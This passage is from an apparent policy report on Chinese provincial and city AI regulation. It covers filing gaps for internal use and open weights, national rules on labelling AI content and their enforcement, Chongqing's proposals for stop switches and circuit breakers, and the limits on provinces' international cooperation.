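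Article 44 doesn't exempt anyone from the filing system, which began nine months after the regulation took effect. If the earpiece used generative AI and could influence public opinion, its maker would still have to apply to Guangdong's cyberspace office.

#### Shanghai

Under Article 65, Shanghai's compliance review for listed high-risk products follows "the principle of necessity, legitimacy and controllability". The article doesn't set out specific questions, but a reviewer could ask whether a shopping centre needs to recognise customers' faces, whether its purpose is lawful and whether staff can switch the system off.

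The stated aim of the lighter rules for lower-risk products is to "promote their trial application". Under the same article, the city is only to "explore" a sandbox. The regulation doesn't set conditions for entry, limits on the number of users or a rule for ending a trial that goes wrong, all of which a working sandbox would need.

Responsibility for road tests of self-driving vehicles is clearer. Article 43 allows tests and demonstrations on ordinary roads and expressways, and assigns the detailed rules to the city's economy, transport and police departments.

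Two other ideas in the text from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress could have changed the local system more. Article 9 calls for officials to explore a "negative list" for AI research and applications, which would normally leave anything not on the list open to companies. Article 16 proposes a local filing system for models that have already been tested, with a focus on their data, design and training. Shanghai wrote this almost a year before national filing for generative AI began, and the national system now serves much of the same purpose. Local filing could still be useful for models the national system doesn't cover, such as one that controls factory equipment.

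#### Beijing

Beijing's 2023 measures on general-purpose AI included a pilot of "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎监管) in the Zhongguancun technology district. In Chinese policy, the phrase usually means giving a new industry room to develop and intervening when a serious problem appears.

The measures are a policy document, so they can't waive duties set by national rules. A Zhongguancun company with a public chatbot must go through filing like a company anywhere else. City officials could use the pilot to give earlier advice, or to give a warning instead of a fine where the law allows either. This might help a small company a lot, but it adds no safety test, and it is unclear whether the pilot changed how officials treated any product.

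#### Hangzhou's robots

Hangzhou's standing committee passed a regulation on 29 December 2025 on embodied AI robots, which perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act physically. EHangzhou's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* describes it as the country's first local regulation on the subject. The city published a separate, broader draft regulation on AI in July 2026.

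Hangzhou has more than 80% of China's market for four-legged robots and more than half of its market for humanoid ones. Hangzhou's regulation accordingly encourages government purchases and first trials of new robots, but it also requires graded supervision and safeguards for public security. Because Hangzhou is an ordinary city, the provincial legislature had to approve the regulation before it could take effect.

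An earlier draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, shows how the city planned to do this. Its safety chapter has four articles:

- Developers, manufacturers and users must follow national law and compulsory technical standards.
- They must follow ethical requirements and make sure that robots always respect "safety constraints and human values" (安全约束和人类价值观) in complex interactions.
- They must protect data throughout its use, and report leaks or tampering that involve national security or personal privacy.
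- The city must supervise robots according to their level of intelligence and where they work, and explore a sandbox.

The clause on human values is unusually close to a duty to align AI systems. It uses 应当 ("shall"), applies to companies and concerns how the robot behaves. None of the Shenzhen, Shanghai, Beijing or Anhui texts goes as far. If the final regulation kept this wording, a city better known for promoting robots has one of the most direct alignment duties in local Chinese law. However, the draft provides no way to test for compliance, and "human values" is too vague for manufacturers to know which values an inspector would apply.

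The draft's supervision article also allows an "observation period" (观察期) for enforcement, during which officials would first use reminders, advice, warnings and meetings, provided that public safety, data and consumers remain protected. This is sensible for a robot that misreads a delivery address, but harder to apply to a humanoid robot that has knocked someone over, because public safety is then already in question. The draft also doesn't specify how long the period would last or who would end it.

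Neither the draft's safety chapter nor EHangzhou's account of the final text mentions an approval that every robot needs before sale. The draft does call for platforms where companies can have robots tested, and for exploring ways to recognise test results across regions. Shanghai's regulation has a similar aim for technical standards and test data in the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Hangzhou. If the cities recognised each other's results, a manufacturer could avoid repeating the same test in each one, but a poor test in one city would also count in the others.

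### What filing leaves out

The generative AI measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use, as the Han Kun lawyers explain. A bank in Shanghai can give its staff an AI assistant without filing it, and a laboratory in Beijing can train a more capable model than any on the list and use it internally. The law firm also lists news publishing, film production and artistic creation as exceptions, though other national rules can apply to them.

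| Situation | Does it need filing or registration? |
|---|---|
| General chatbot for the mainland public, on the company's own model | Filing |
| Public app that directly calls a filed model | Registration, if it can influence opinion |
| Generative AI running on a customer's phone | Filing, in the cases on the CAC's list |
| Research or internal use | No |
| Chatbot available only to people abroad | Apparently not |
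| Model weights posted online for download | Apparently not, unless someone also offers a public service |

A service still falls under the filing system if its model runs on the customer's own device. The CAC added ten services for phones to its list between July and October 2026. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline displayed beside the 第一财经 article *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The authorities evidently care more about whether the public can use a service than about where the model runs.

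The exemption for internal use is reasonable if the main concern is what a chatbot tells the public, but it is poorly suited to risks that don't depend on a public audience. An AI agent with access to a company's network could damage other systems before anyone outside the company had used it, and the company's own staff could misuse a model that can provide information about dangerous viruses. The ethics review measures cover some of this work, but they require review by an outside panel for only three types of project.

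The measures are less clear about open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware and change it. The measures treat a company that offers a model to the public through an API as a service provider, but they don't mention publishing weights. The Han Kun survey of seven sets of national AI rules, one of them still a draft, doesn't identify any requirement for publishing them either.

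On the most natural reading of the rules, posting a model's weights alone doesn't require filing, because the developer is publishing the model rather than answering users' questions. A regulator could still treat the download as a service to the public. A developer that also runs its own chatbot has to file that chatbot, so the authorities may well have tested a version of the model by the time the weights are posted.

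That test would cover the chatbot with its filters and instructions in place, but someone who downloads the model's weights can remove both. The filing requirement would apply again if a company in China used the altered model for a public chatbot, but not if a person ran it privately or a company used it only abroad. A laboratory without its own chatbot could apparently release a model's weights before any provincial office had examined the model.

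## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, national rules have required two kinds of label on AI-generated content. People can see or hear an **explicit label**, such as the words "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the corner of a picture. An **implicit label** is information inside the file that software can read but users rarely notice.

### Local clauses and their dates

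The national government addressed labelling before the provinces did. The Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations of 2022 didn't require labels, although national rules on recommendation algorithms already addressed labelling. The national provisions on deep synthesis, which took effect on 10 January 2023, required clear labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public.

Shanghai's 2023 measures don't mention labels either. At least one of the other five local policies in Concordia AI's comparison probably does, since labelling was one of the subjects compared. Such a clause would have come after the deep synthesis provisions but before the more detailed national rules of 2025. It might support research on watermarks or encourage companies to use them, but not make them compulsory.

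The AI statutes that Xiamen, Hangzhou and Jiangsu were drafting in 2026 come after the national rules. A provincial statute could still go further, for example by requiring watermarks that the national rules only encourage, as long as it didn't conflict with higher law.

### What the national rules require

The main text is the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator. A mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day as the Measures.

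The CAC's published answers about the measures call them a "normative document" (规范性文件) that fills in the details of earlier rules. The measures set no fines, and Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and regulations, much as the ethics review measures do.

Companies that generate content have the most duties. They must add an explicit label if their service could confuse the public, such as chatbots and tools for voice cloning, face swapping and text-to-video. If users can download or copy the content, the file must contain the explicit label too. Companies must also put an implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content.

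Some users, such as film editors, may have a good reason to want content without an explicit label. Article 9 allows a company to supply it if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The company must record who received the content and keep those records for at least six months.

App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check their labelling documents. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or provide tools for doing so.

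The standard is precise about the size and position of explicit labels. On pictures and videos, the text must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side of the image. For a phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, that means:

1,080 × 0.05 = 54 pixels

A video's label must appear at the edge or in a corner of the opening frame and stay there for at least two seconds. Labels in the middle or at the end of the video are optional. Audio can carry either a spoken notice or a rhythm of "short long, short short", which is Morse code for "AI".

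#### The information in the file

The implicit label has seven fields.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that generated the content |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the company, such as a digital signature |
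| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform distributing the content |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

None of the fields is for the user's name, so to find out who made a video, investigators would have to ask the company to match the content number to an account.

A file may contain only one such label, with space for one platform. If a video spreads from Douyin to Weibo and then to Bilibili, the label probably can't record the whole route, so investigators would also need the platforms' own records.

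Software must also be able to find the label within the file. TC260 issued a guide for common image formats, including JPEG, PNG and GIF, four days before the rules took effect (Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*).

#### Why watermarks are optional

A digital watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself. Metadata is stored alongside the content, so a person can remove it without changing the picture or sound. A good watermark is harder to remove and may survive a screenshot.

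The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. According to the CAC's answers, adding watermarks to multimedia files, or putting implicit labels in text, is still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The CAC chose metadata partly because it was cheap, which made the rule easier for small companies to follow. But metadata, the compulsory implicit label, is easier to lose than a watermark.

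### A video that loses its labels

Suppose a man in Chengdu, Sichuan, uses an AI service to make a 20-second video of a warehouse fire that never happened. The service puts "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in a corner for the first two seconds. In the metadata, it sets the Label field to 1 and adds its own name and a content number.

The man downloads the video, cuts the first two seconds and makes a screen recording of the rest. Cutting the opening removes the explicit label. The recording is a new file, so it doesn't have the original metadata. If he did this to hide the video's origin, he has broken Article 10.

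He then uploads the recording to a video platform. The platform has to remind him to declare AI-generated content, but he declares nothing. It must also check the file's metadata, where it finds no label. The platform's next step depends on whether it detects other signs of AI.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Value in the Label field |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label confirming that the content is AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
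| No implicit label, but the user declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| Nothing | No notice required | None |

If the platform's software detects that the smoke moves unnaturally, the platform must mark the video as suspected AI content and add its own name and a new content number to the metadata. Otherwise, the video goes online without the mark.

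The measures set no minimum accuracy for the software, so a platform with a poor detector would add fewer "suspected" notices than one with a good detector and could still appear to comply. But stricter detection would put the notice on more real videos, including footage of real fires.

### Evidence on compliance

On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced an enforcement action against unlabelled AI content. The authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes the action as the first major one disclosed since labelling became mandatory.

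The law firm Merits & Tree summarised the CAC's examples in its February bulletin:

- invented stories, such as a dog saving a baby at a railway station
- face swaps and cloned voices of athletes, actors and business leaders
- fake pictures and videos of fires
- violent or vulgar versions of children's cartoon characters
- tools and lessons for removing AI labels

Most of these posts were false or harmful as well as unlabelled. An unlabelled AI picture of a sunset may break the same rule, but the examples don't show anyone being punished for something so harmless.

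Later figures are even harder to interpret because they combine AI labels with other kinds of labels. The table also includes figures from MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), a China Daily report by Li Hongyang (2026) and a May report by Yicai Global (2026).

| Reported | Action | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 13,421 accounts penalised and over 543,000 items removed | Unlabelled AI content, much of it false |
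| March 2026 | Over 37,000 videos removed, 3,400 accounts suspended and 600,000 videos labelled by six platforms in about a month | AI content, fictional scenes and staged marketing |
| 3 May 2026 | Over 98,000 accounts penalised | Missing news sources, missing AI labels and unmarked fiction |
| 12 May 2026 | Over 520,000 videos removed and 68,000 accounts penalised since January | Short-video labelling in general |

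The rows may overlap, so adding them up could count some items twice. In the March figures, platforms labelled about 16 videos for each one they removed. Adding a label is a sensible remedy when the video is harmless and its creator forgot to include one.

None of these counts measures the share of AI-generated content that has a label. Chinese users made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The 543,000 items removed in February would be less than 0.03% of that number, but the two figures cover different periods and types of content, so the comparison is only rough.

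A rise in removals could mean more violations or more inspections. An independent auditor could measure compliance better by uploading AI-generated videos to each platform, some with their metadata intact and some without, and counting how many received the right notice. The auditor would also need to upload real videos to find out how often platforms wrongly marked them as AI-generated.

#### The ByteDance cases

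The clearest evidence about companies that generate content comes from April 2026, when the CAC named three products of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin: the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the character app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the content generator Jimeng (Dreamina). Inspections had found that all three failed to label AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

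By then, the rules had been in force for almost eight months. ByteDance has far more money and engineers than most AI companies, so a lack of resources is an unlikely explanation. However, three products from one company can't show how common the problem is.

The CAC directed its local offices to summon the operators (MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026)). Xinhua lists inquiries, orders to fix the problems and warnings, with further penalties for the individuals responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures (TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026)).

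### Ways around the labels

When AI-generated images carry no label, victims of fraud can have little evidence to work with, as a fruit seller in Jiaxing, Zhejiang, found. His online shop received nine refund claims in three months, with photos of rotten, dried-out or worm-eaten citrus fruit. His daughter noticed what looked like a cropped watermark in the corner of one photo (Huanqiu's *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款*).

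She sent the shopping platform the photos and her father's videos of the fruit being packed. The platform rejected the appeal for lack of evidence, and its customer service told her it couldn't determine whether AI had made the pictures. The orders were worth less than 1,000 yuan in total, too little for a criminal fraud case. The labelling measures may not have helped even with better software, because a platform's duty to check files covers published content, and buyers send refund photos privately.

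A digital signature in the reserved metadata field could reveal that someone changed the label from "AI-generated" to something else, but it would not help if someone removed the whole label, because the signature would be gone too.

Open models create a different gap because the duty to label content at the source, like the filing duty, covers only services offered to the public. No company has to label what a person makes with a downloaded model. The person must still declare the content when posting it, but someone planning a fraud is unlikely to do so, which leaves the platform's detector as the only safeguard.

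Pan Helin, an expert quoted by Huanqiu when the rules took effect, expected AI content to become so realistic that labels alone would not be enough, and called for detection technology as well. Some platforms have moved toward detection. RedNote, a social media platform, announced in February 2026 that it would label AI content it detected and limit the reach of posts whose creators had not declared it (TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026)).

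Regulators have responded mainly by pursuing the people who remove labels. The February cases included RedNote accounts that promoted a watermark remover for pictures from ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo that sold similar software and lessons. Closing these shops makes removing labels less convenient, but people can still crop a picture or record a screen.

Since 1 September 2026, regulators have required a prominent label in every episode of AI-generated micro-dramas, which are series with very short episodes (Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026)).

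### What is left for the provinces

The national government sets the technical rules, and provinces mainly check compliance. They can start before a product launches, because Article 12 of the measures requires companies to include labelling documents in their algorithm filings and safety assessments. A provincial cyberspace office can therefore examine a chatbot's labels along with the rest of its application.

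After launch, the deep synthesis provisions make local cyberspace offices responsible for coordinating supervision in their areas. A CAC report from July 2026 describes different methods, as part of a wider campaign against AI misuse:

- **Jiangsu** opened a special channel for public complaints about five kinds of violation, including missing AI labels.
- **Beijing** combined platforms' own checks with regular inspections, technical screening and investigation of tips.
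- **Guangdong** used technical inspections, human review, site visits and meetings with companies, with several departments working together.

Of the three methods, the CAC linked only Jiangsu's specifically to labels. Complaints can reveal videos that software misses, but a complaint channel works best for obvious fakes because few people will report a convincing one.

Shanghai put more emphasis on guidance. Its regulators pushed platforms to audit themselves and published explanations of AI risks for the public, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Self-audits can cover more content than a small government office could, but they rely on platforms to check their own detectors.

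Companies based in one province can also affect labelling in others. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, added a special review of filing and labels to its app store. Apps from Sichuan or Fujian have to pass the same review to reach Huawei's users.

Provinces could also pay for better tools. Shanghai's AI vouchers have no separate category for detecting AI content. Li Qiangzhi of CAICT called for coordination between platforms and wider access to security tools (Li, 2025). A province could support this by funding a shared detector, or a service that lets platforms look up content numbers from the metadata. The detector would probably help small platforms most, since they have less data and fewer engineers than Douyin or WeChat. The lookup service would work only for files that still had their metadata labels.

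## Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response

An AI service can pass its checks before launch, carry the right labels and still go wrong months later. Monitoring should detect the problem, early warning should reach the people who can act on it, and emergency response should limit the damage. Xi Jinping has called for all three. Local governments use the same terms, but in Chongqing's 2026 plan, for example, the warning systems use AI to detect pollution, traffic accidents and failing bridges rather than problems with AI services.

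### Warnings about AI and warnings from AI

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* includes a category labelled "Early warning of risks/disasters". A city could fall under this label by monitoring AI systems for signs of danger or by using AI to monitor rivers, hillsides and power lines, but only monitoring the AI systems is a safety measure for AI.

Concordia AI didn't quote the clauses behind the category, so it's unclear how many of the six policies from 2023 and 2024 deal with AI's own risks. Its summary mentions risk foresight, which suggests that at least one does. The word "disasters" suggests that another may be about floods or accidents. Shanghai's measures on large models, one of the six, contain neither kind of clause.

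Such clauses are easiest to sort by what the system monitors. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026–2030, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), contains several kinds of clause, and the table lists them alongside the two city regulations of 2022.

| Clause | What the system watches | Is it about AI's own risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen regulation, Article 66 | High-risk AI applications | Yes |
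| Shanghai regulation, Article 52 | Financial risks | No |
| Chongqing plan, chapter 4 | Air and water quality, dangerous roads, bridges, pipes and power supply | No |
| Chongqing plan, chapter 4 | Risk of unemployment | No |
| Chongqing plan, chapter 4 | Cyber threats and harmful online content | Partly, since AI can produce both |
| Chongqing plan, chapter 7 | Capabilities of AI models | Yes, but only monitoring |

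The plan's chapter on uses of AI includes the term "early warning" (预警) about a dozen times, but its chapter on AI safety doesn't include it at all. One passage calls for better "warning and emergency response" (预警和应急响应) in the city's pipes, tunnels, transport and electricity. Xi used the same terms in his call about AI itself, so a keyword search would wrongly count this passage as a response to it.

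### The national wording

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told them that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". The official summary called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

Earlier central statements were less specific. In 2024 the Third Plenum, a major Party meeting, referred only to "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety". AI Safety in China described the 2025 wording as among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document, and suggested that it might mean new standards or regulations would come sooner. But the 2025 summary referred to AI in general and did not name any type, such as generative AI or AGI.

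National bodies then took up parts of the formula. The draft Cybersecurity Law amendment that legislators reviewed in October 2025 called for stronger monitoring of security risks, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). In its 2026 pilot on ethics review, MIIT addressed early warning by asking cities and provinces to help build a shared network for reporting ethical risks.

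Xi repeated the call on 17 July 2026 in a speech on global governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, he said that AI must always remain under human control and urged building systems for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The passage doesn't divide the work between ministries and provinces.

### Two Chongqing documents

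Chongqing issued its AI plan on 31 July 2026, two weeks after Xi's speech. The city's planning agency, the Development and Reform Commission, also published a consultation draft of an "AI+" development plan for 2026–2030 (*重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*).

The July plan may be the finished version of the draft. Both cover 2026 to 2030, and their safety chapters have the same title, the same four headings and many of the same sentences. But the documents have different names and figures, so they could be separate plans that share some text. The draft gives a figure of 89 AI companies in the city in 2025 and a target of 200 by 2030, while the July plan gives 392 and 1,000.

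Their safety chapters differ most in how precise they are.

| Subject | Consultation draft | July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | Continuous monitoring and "dynamic control", plus filing for services that can influence opinion | A monitoring mechanism for model capabilities |
| High-risk uses | Strict entry rules, continuous supervision, filing, testing and product recalls, with medicine and finance as examples | Strict entry rules and continuing supervision, with no examples |
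| Low-risk uses | Self-testing, information reports, checks by app platforms and industry self-discipline | Lenient supervision |
| Highly autonomous agents | Explore limits on behaviour, with compulsory stop switches and explainable logs | Explore limits on behaviour, with a sandbox and testing |
| Emergency control | "Circuit breaker" for AI safety and "one-click control" | "Circuit breaker" and "one-click control" |
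| Responsible departments | Cyberspace, police, data and market regulators | Cross-department supervision, with no departments named |
| Goal for 2030 | Safety assessments across key industries and compliance reviews of all high-risk algorithms | A largely complete system of safety governance |

If the July plan replaced the draft, the city dropped several of the draft's firmest safety measures. It may have been cutting detail throughout rather than choosing to relax those measures, since the July plan runs to 39 pages and the draft's contents list goes up to page 64. The July plan also leaves out some concessions to companies. The draft would have exempted low-risk experiments from compulsory assessment and given companies in a sandbox temporary immunity.

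The July plan also makes a concession on rules for new technology, proposing a transition period and an "observation period" like the one in Hangzhou's draft robot regulation. It doesn't specify how long either would last or which products would qualify.

#### Stop switches and circuit breakers

Chongqing's draft calls for developers to build a stop switch and an action log into AI agents. The switch lets a person shut down an agent that is doing something harmful, and the log helps investigators find out why it happened. The draft uses the word 强制 ("compulsory"), but the sentence starts with 探索 ("explore"), and a policy document can't impose a new duty on private developers anyway. Chongqing's people's congress could make the idea a binding rule. The city could also require stop switches in the agents it buys.

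"Circuit breaker" (熔断) and "one-click control" (一键管控) suggest something larger, perhaps a way for officials to cut off a service across the city. Neither document explains what would be cut off, who could order it or what would justify it. In the July plan, the two phrases come at the end of a sentence about using AI for cybersecurity, so they may refer to disconnecting a network under attack, not to suspending a faulty model. The draft expressly calls the mechanism an AI safety circuit breaker, but mentions it straight after real-time content filtering, which suggests a tool for blocking posts as much as one for stopping agents.

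Such a control would be easiest to build for AI that the city runs itself. The July plan calls for deploying a general-purpose model centrally and helping public institutions and companies use it. The operator of a shared model can withdraw access. To shut down a private company's agent running on the company's own servers, the city would need the company's help and a legal basis for the order.

#### Departments, deadlines and targets

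The draft calls for four kinds of regulator to carry out joint inspections. The July plan makes the city's "AI+" coordination group responsible for getting departments to work together. But the plan's safety chapter doesn't give any department the lead, so a company with an urgent problem would have to work out whom to call.

Neither safety chapter gives a date for the circuit breaker, the monitoring mechanism or the limits on agents. The only deadline is the end of the plan in 2030, although the July plan also provides for a midterm evaluation.

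The July plan sets two numerical safety targets for 2030. Illegal information should make up no more than 5% of training data, and at least 90% of the content that models generate should pass inspection. The plan marks both as "binding" (约束性), unlike its other 11 targets, which are "expected". But a note under the table describes all the targets as guidance and policy reference, so a company wouldn't break the law by missing one.

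Both targets measure content, so a model could meet them and still help someone attack a computer network. The limit on training data is slightly looser than the 4% of unacceptable samples that the 2024 national test allowed, though the two may not count the same things. The draft's third binding target, to replace at least 60% of core AI hardware and software with domestic products, had more to do with foreign suppliers than with dangerous models.

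The plan's research chapter comes closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. It supports research on model robustness, explainability and value alignment (价值对齐), and on "behavioural fences" (行为围栏) that would keep agents within the law in public and private places. It also calls for safety-testing facilities. These clauses count as "support". The separate supply-chain clause calls for routine risk checks on AI chips, basic algorithm libraries, open-source models and development tools. A city could use these checks to find a compromised model before many local companies had installed it.

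### The Hangzhou and Xiamen drafts

A local regulation could create the duties that Chongqing's plan can't. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine 瞭望, describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking safety regulation. The Hangzhou and Xiamen drafts provide limited support for this view.

Hangzhou published its draft regulation on 27 July 2026. The draft would set up mechanisms for assessing AI safety risks and handling emergencies, according to the July 2026 bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, which used AI tools to prepare part of the issue. If the final regulation gives officials or companies specific duties in an emergency, it would go further than Chongqing's plan.

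The draft also proposes graded safety assessments for open-source technology, according to 黄 (2026), *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. These could help fill a gap in the national rules, which apparently allow a developer to post a model's weights online without filing. Such assessments matter more in Hangzhou than in most cities because DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have both released open models, are based there. The draft also includes an exemption from liability for open-source data and a whole chapter on promoting open source, so the assessments would have to work alongside strong encouragement to publish. They may also address flaws in software code instead of dangerous abilities in models.

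Hangzhou's draft proposes a "monitoring, analysis and early warning" mechanism that would track how AI affects industries, occupations and jobs, and pairs it with help for people who need to change careers. Chongqing's consultation draft has a similar clause, which lists software outsourcing, legal and financial assistance, data entry and standardised report writing as jobs at high risk of replacement. Losing a job to AI is a real harm, but labour-market monitoring would not detect a malfunctioning AI agent.

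Xiamen published its draft AI industry promotion regulations on 15 July and gave them a first reading on 26 August. The draft's chapter on safety governance set different levels of supervision for different risks. *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (蔡, 2026) describes the approach as tolerant, prudent and supportive of innovation, much like Beijing's policy for Zhongguancun. The account mentions no emergency mechanism.

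The draft went to a second reading on 21 October. *厦门市人大常委会审议四部法规草案* (沈, 2026), a report of that session, lists infrastructure, industrial development, applications and support measures among the draft's contents. The list is partial, so the draft may well still include the safety chapter. Judging by these accounts, Hangzhou has proposed more on safety, even though Xiamen's special economic zone powers give it more freedom to legislate.

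Guangzhou's draft contains a firmer clause than either. *广州拟为人工智能立法* (曹 and 郭, 2026) reports that the revised version, published on 17 August 2026, would, among other things, prohibit people researching or using AI from running it in areas such as self-driving or medical assistance without "an effective safety intervention mechanism" (有效的安全干预机制). This resembles the stop switch in Chongqing's consultation draft, but it could be legally binding as part of a regulation. The clause does not specify who must be able to intervene, which could be a driver, a doctor or a remote operator.

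### What a working system needs

Suppose a hospital in Chongqing uses an AI agent to order medicines, and one night the agent starts ordering the wrong doses. A working system would need five things:

1. **A definition of an incident.** The hospital has to know whether a wrong order counts if a nurse catches it in time.
2. **A duty to report.** Either the hospital or the developer must tell someone, within a fixed number of hours.
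3. **A threshold for action.** One wrong order may need only a correction, while the same error in ten hospitals may call for a citywide warning.
4. **A responsible office.** Otherwise the health, cyberspace and market regulators could each leave the case to the others.
5. **The power to stop the service.** An official needs legal authority to suspend the agent, and the hospital needs a way to order medicines without it.

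The table compares these needs with the two Chongqing documents and with what the published accounts of the Hangzhou and Xiamen drafts describe.

| Part | Chongqing consultation draft | Chongqing July plan | Hangzhou draft | Xiamen draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definition | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reporting duty | Only "information reports" for low-risk uses | No | Unclear | Unclear |
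| Threshold for action | Risk levels only | Risk levels only | Risk levels for open source | Risk levels only |
| Responsible office | Four kinds of regulator | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Power to stop a service | Recalls, stop switches and a circuit breaker, without new legal powers | Circuit breaker, without new legal powers | Emergency handling, details unclear | Unclear |

Risk levels can only partly substitute for a threshold, because they determine how closely officials supervise a product before an incident but not when officials should step in afterwards. The consultation draft gives medicine as an example of high risk, so the hospital's agent would probably qualify, but the draft doesn't specify how many wrong doses should trigger a recall.

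The missing reporting duty is probably the most serious gap, because officials can't respond to a failure they don't know about. Both Chongqing documents propose using the credit system, which records companies' misconduct, to penalize firms that hide information about defects. This would give companies some reason to disclose known defects but no reason to look for others, and neither proposal sets a deadline for disclosure.

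Other laws could cover parts of the hospital case. If the agent also leaked patients' records, the hospital would have duties under the rules on personal data. A wrong dose with no leak would fall under medical rules, which may treat it as an ordinary hospital error. Officials could then miss that the same agent was making the same mistake elsewhere.

### Who monitors AI now

Much of the existing duty to prepare for failures falls on companies under national rules, which apply whether or not a province writes its own. Under the 2026 ethics review measures, developers seeking approval for a project must submit plans for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies. The measures on AI companions also make providers responsible for managing contingency plans, according to Merits & Tree.

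Some companies also watch for misuse while their services are running. In a July 2026 report on its campaign against AI misuse, the CAC credited the Shanghai company MiniMax with promptly detecting and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. Such monitoring goes beyond screening for forbidden content to catch a dangerous use of a model. But the example comes from a list of companies' good practices and doesn't show how many attempts MiniMax missed or whether it had to report the ones it caught to the authorities.

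Local cyberspace offices can act against a service. During the campaign's first phase, which began in April, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. Zhejiang's office ordered fixes for weak content review, unsafe training data and data poisoning, in which someone plants bad data to corrupt a model's answers.

The first phase concentrated on missing filings, weak safety review and filtering, data poisoning and missing labels. An agent that had all its paperwork in order but began ordering the wrong medicines wouldn't clearly fall under any of these. The warning network that MIIT's pilot set out to build by the end of November 2026 might cover such a case, but only if the participating cities count a malfunction in everyday use as an ethical risk.

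## International cooperation by provinces and cities

Chinese cities can host international organisations, pay for joint research, take part in standards work and arrange exchanges, but they can't make foreign policy. Under Article 16 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (China Daily's English version, 2023), provinces carry out international exchanges "within the specific scope of mandate authorized by the central authorities".

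The rules on treaties are stricter. The State Council concludes treaties, and the national legislature ratifies the important ones. Local governments may not conclude any without special authorisation, as China Justice Observer's *China promulgates regulations for conclusion of international treaties* explains. Shanghai could pay a local laboratory to run safety tests with a foreign partner, but it would need that authorisation to sign a treaty obliging both countries to accept the results.

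Provinces can still influence foreign relations. Chatham House cites Gerald Segal's argument that decentralisation and growing links abroad made them important political actors. That influence comes largely from their role in the economy. They have less to offer on AI safety on their own, because national bodies write the compulsory test for chatbots and complete the filings.

### Cooperation clauses in the local texts

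Of the four policies compared earlier, all but Beijing's have clear clauses on international cooperation. Those three texts make five commitments between them.

| Text | Commitment | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen regulation (2022) | Support foreign exchanges on research, technology and talent | Industry and talent |
| Shenzhen regulation (2022) | Support cooperation on standards | Could be safety or industry |
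| Shanghai regulation (2022) | Offer a platform for cooperation on AI governance and industry | Both |
| Shanghai regulation (2022) | Allow public money for important exchanges | Open |
| Shanghai measures (2023) | Encourage the Lingang trade area to explore cooperation on large models | Mostly industry |

Only one of the five explicitly covers governance, along with industry. Two are mainly about industry and talent, and the other two could concern either governance or industry. A technical standard, for example, might set out how to test a model for dangerous abilities or only how two products exchange data.

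None of the five requires companies to do anything. Shanghai's regulation still matters because it gives the city a lasting legal basis for hosting and funding international events, a role it has played more than any other Chinese city.

### The World AI Conference

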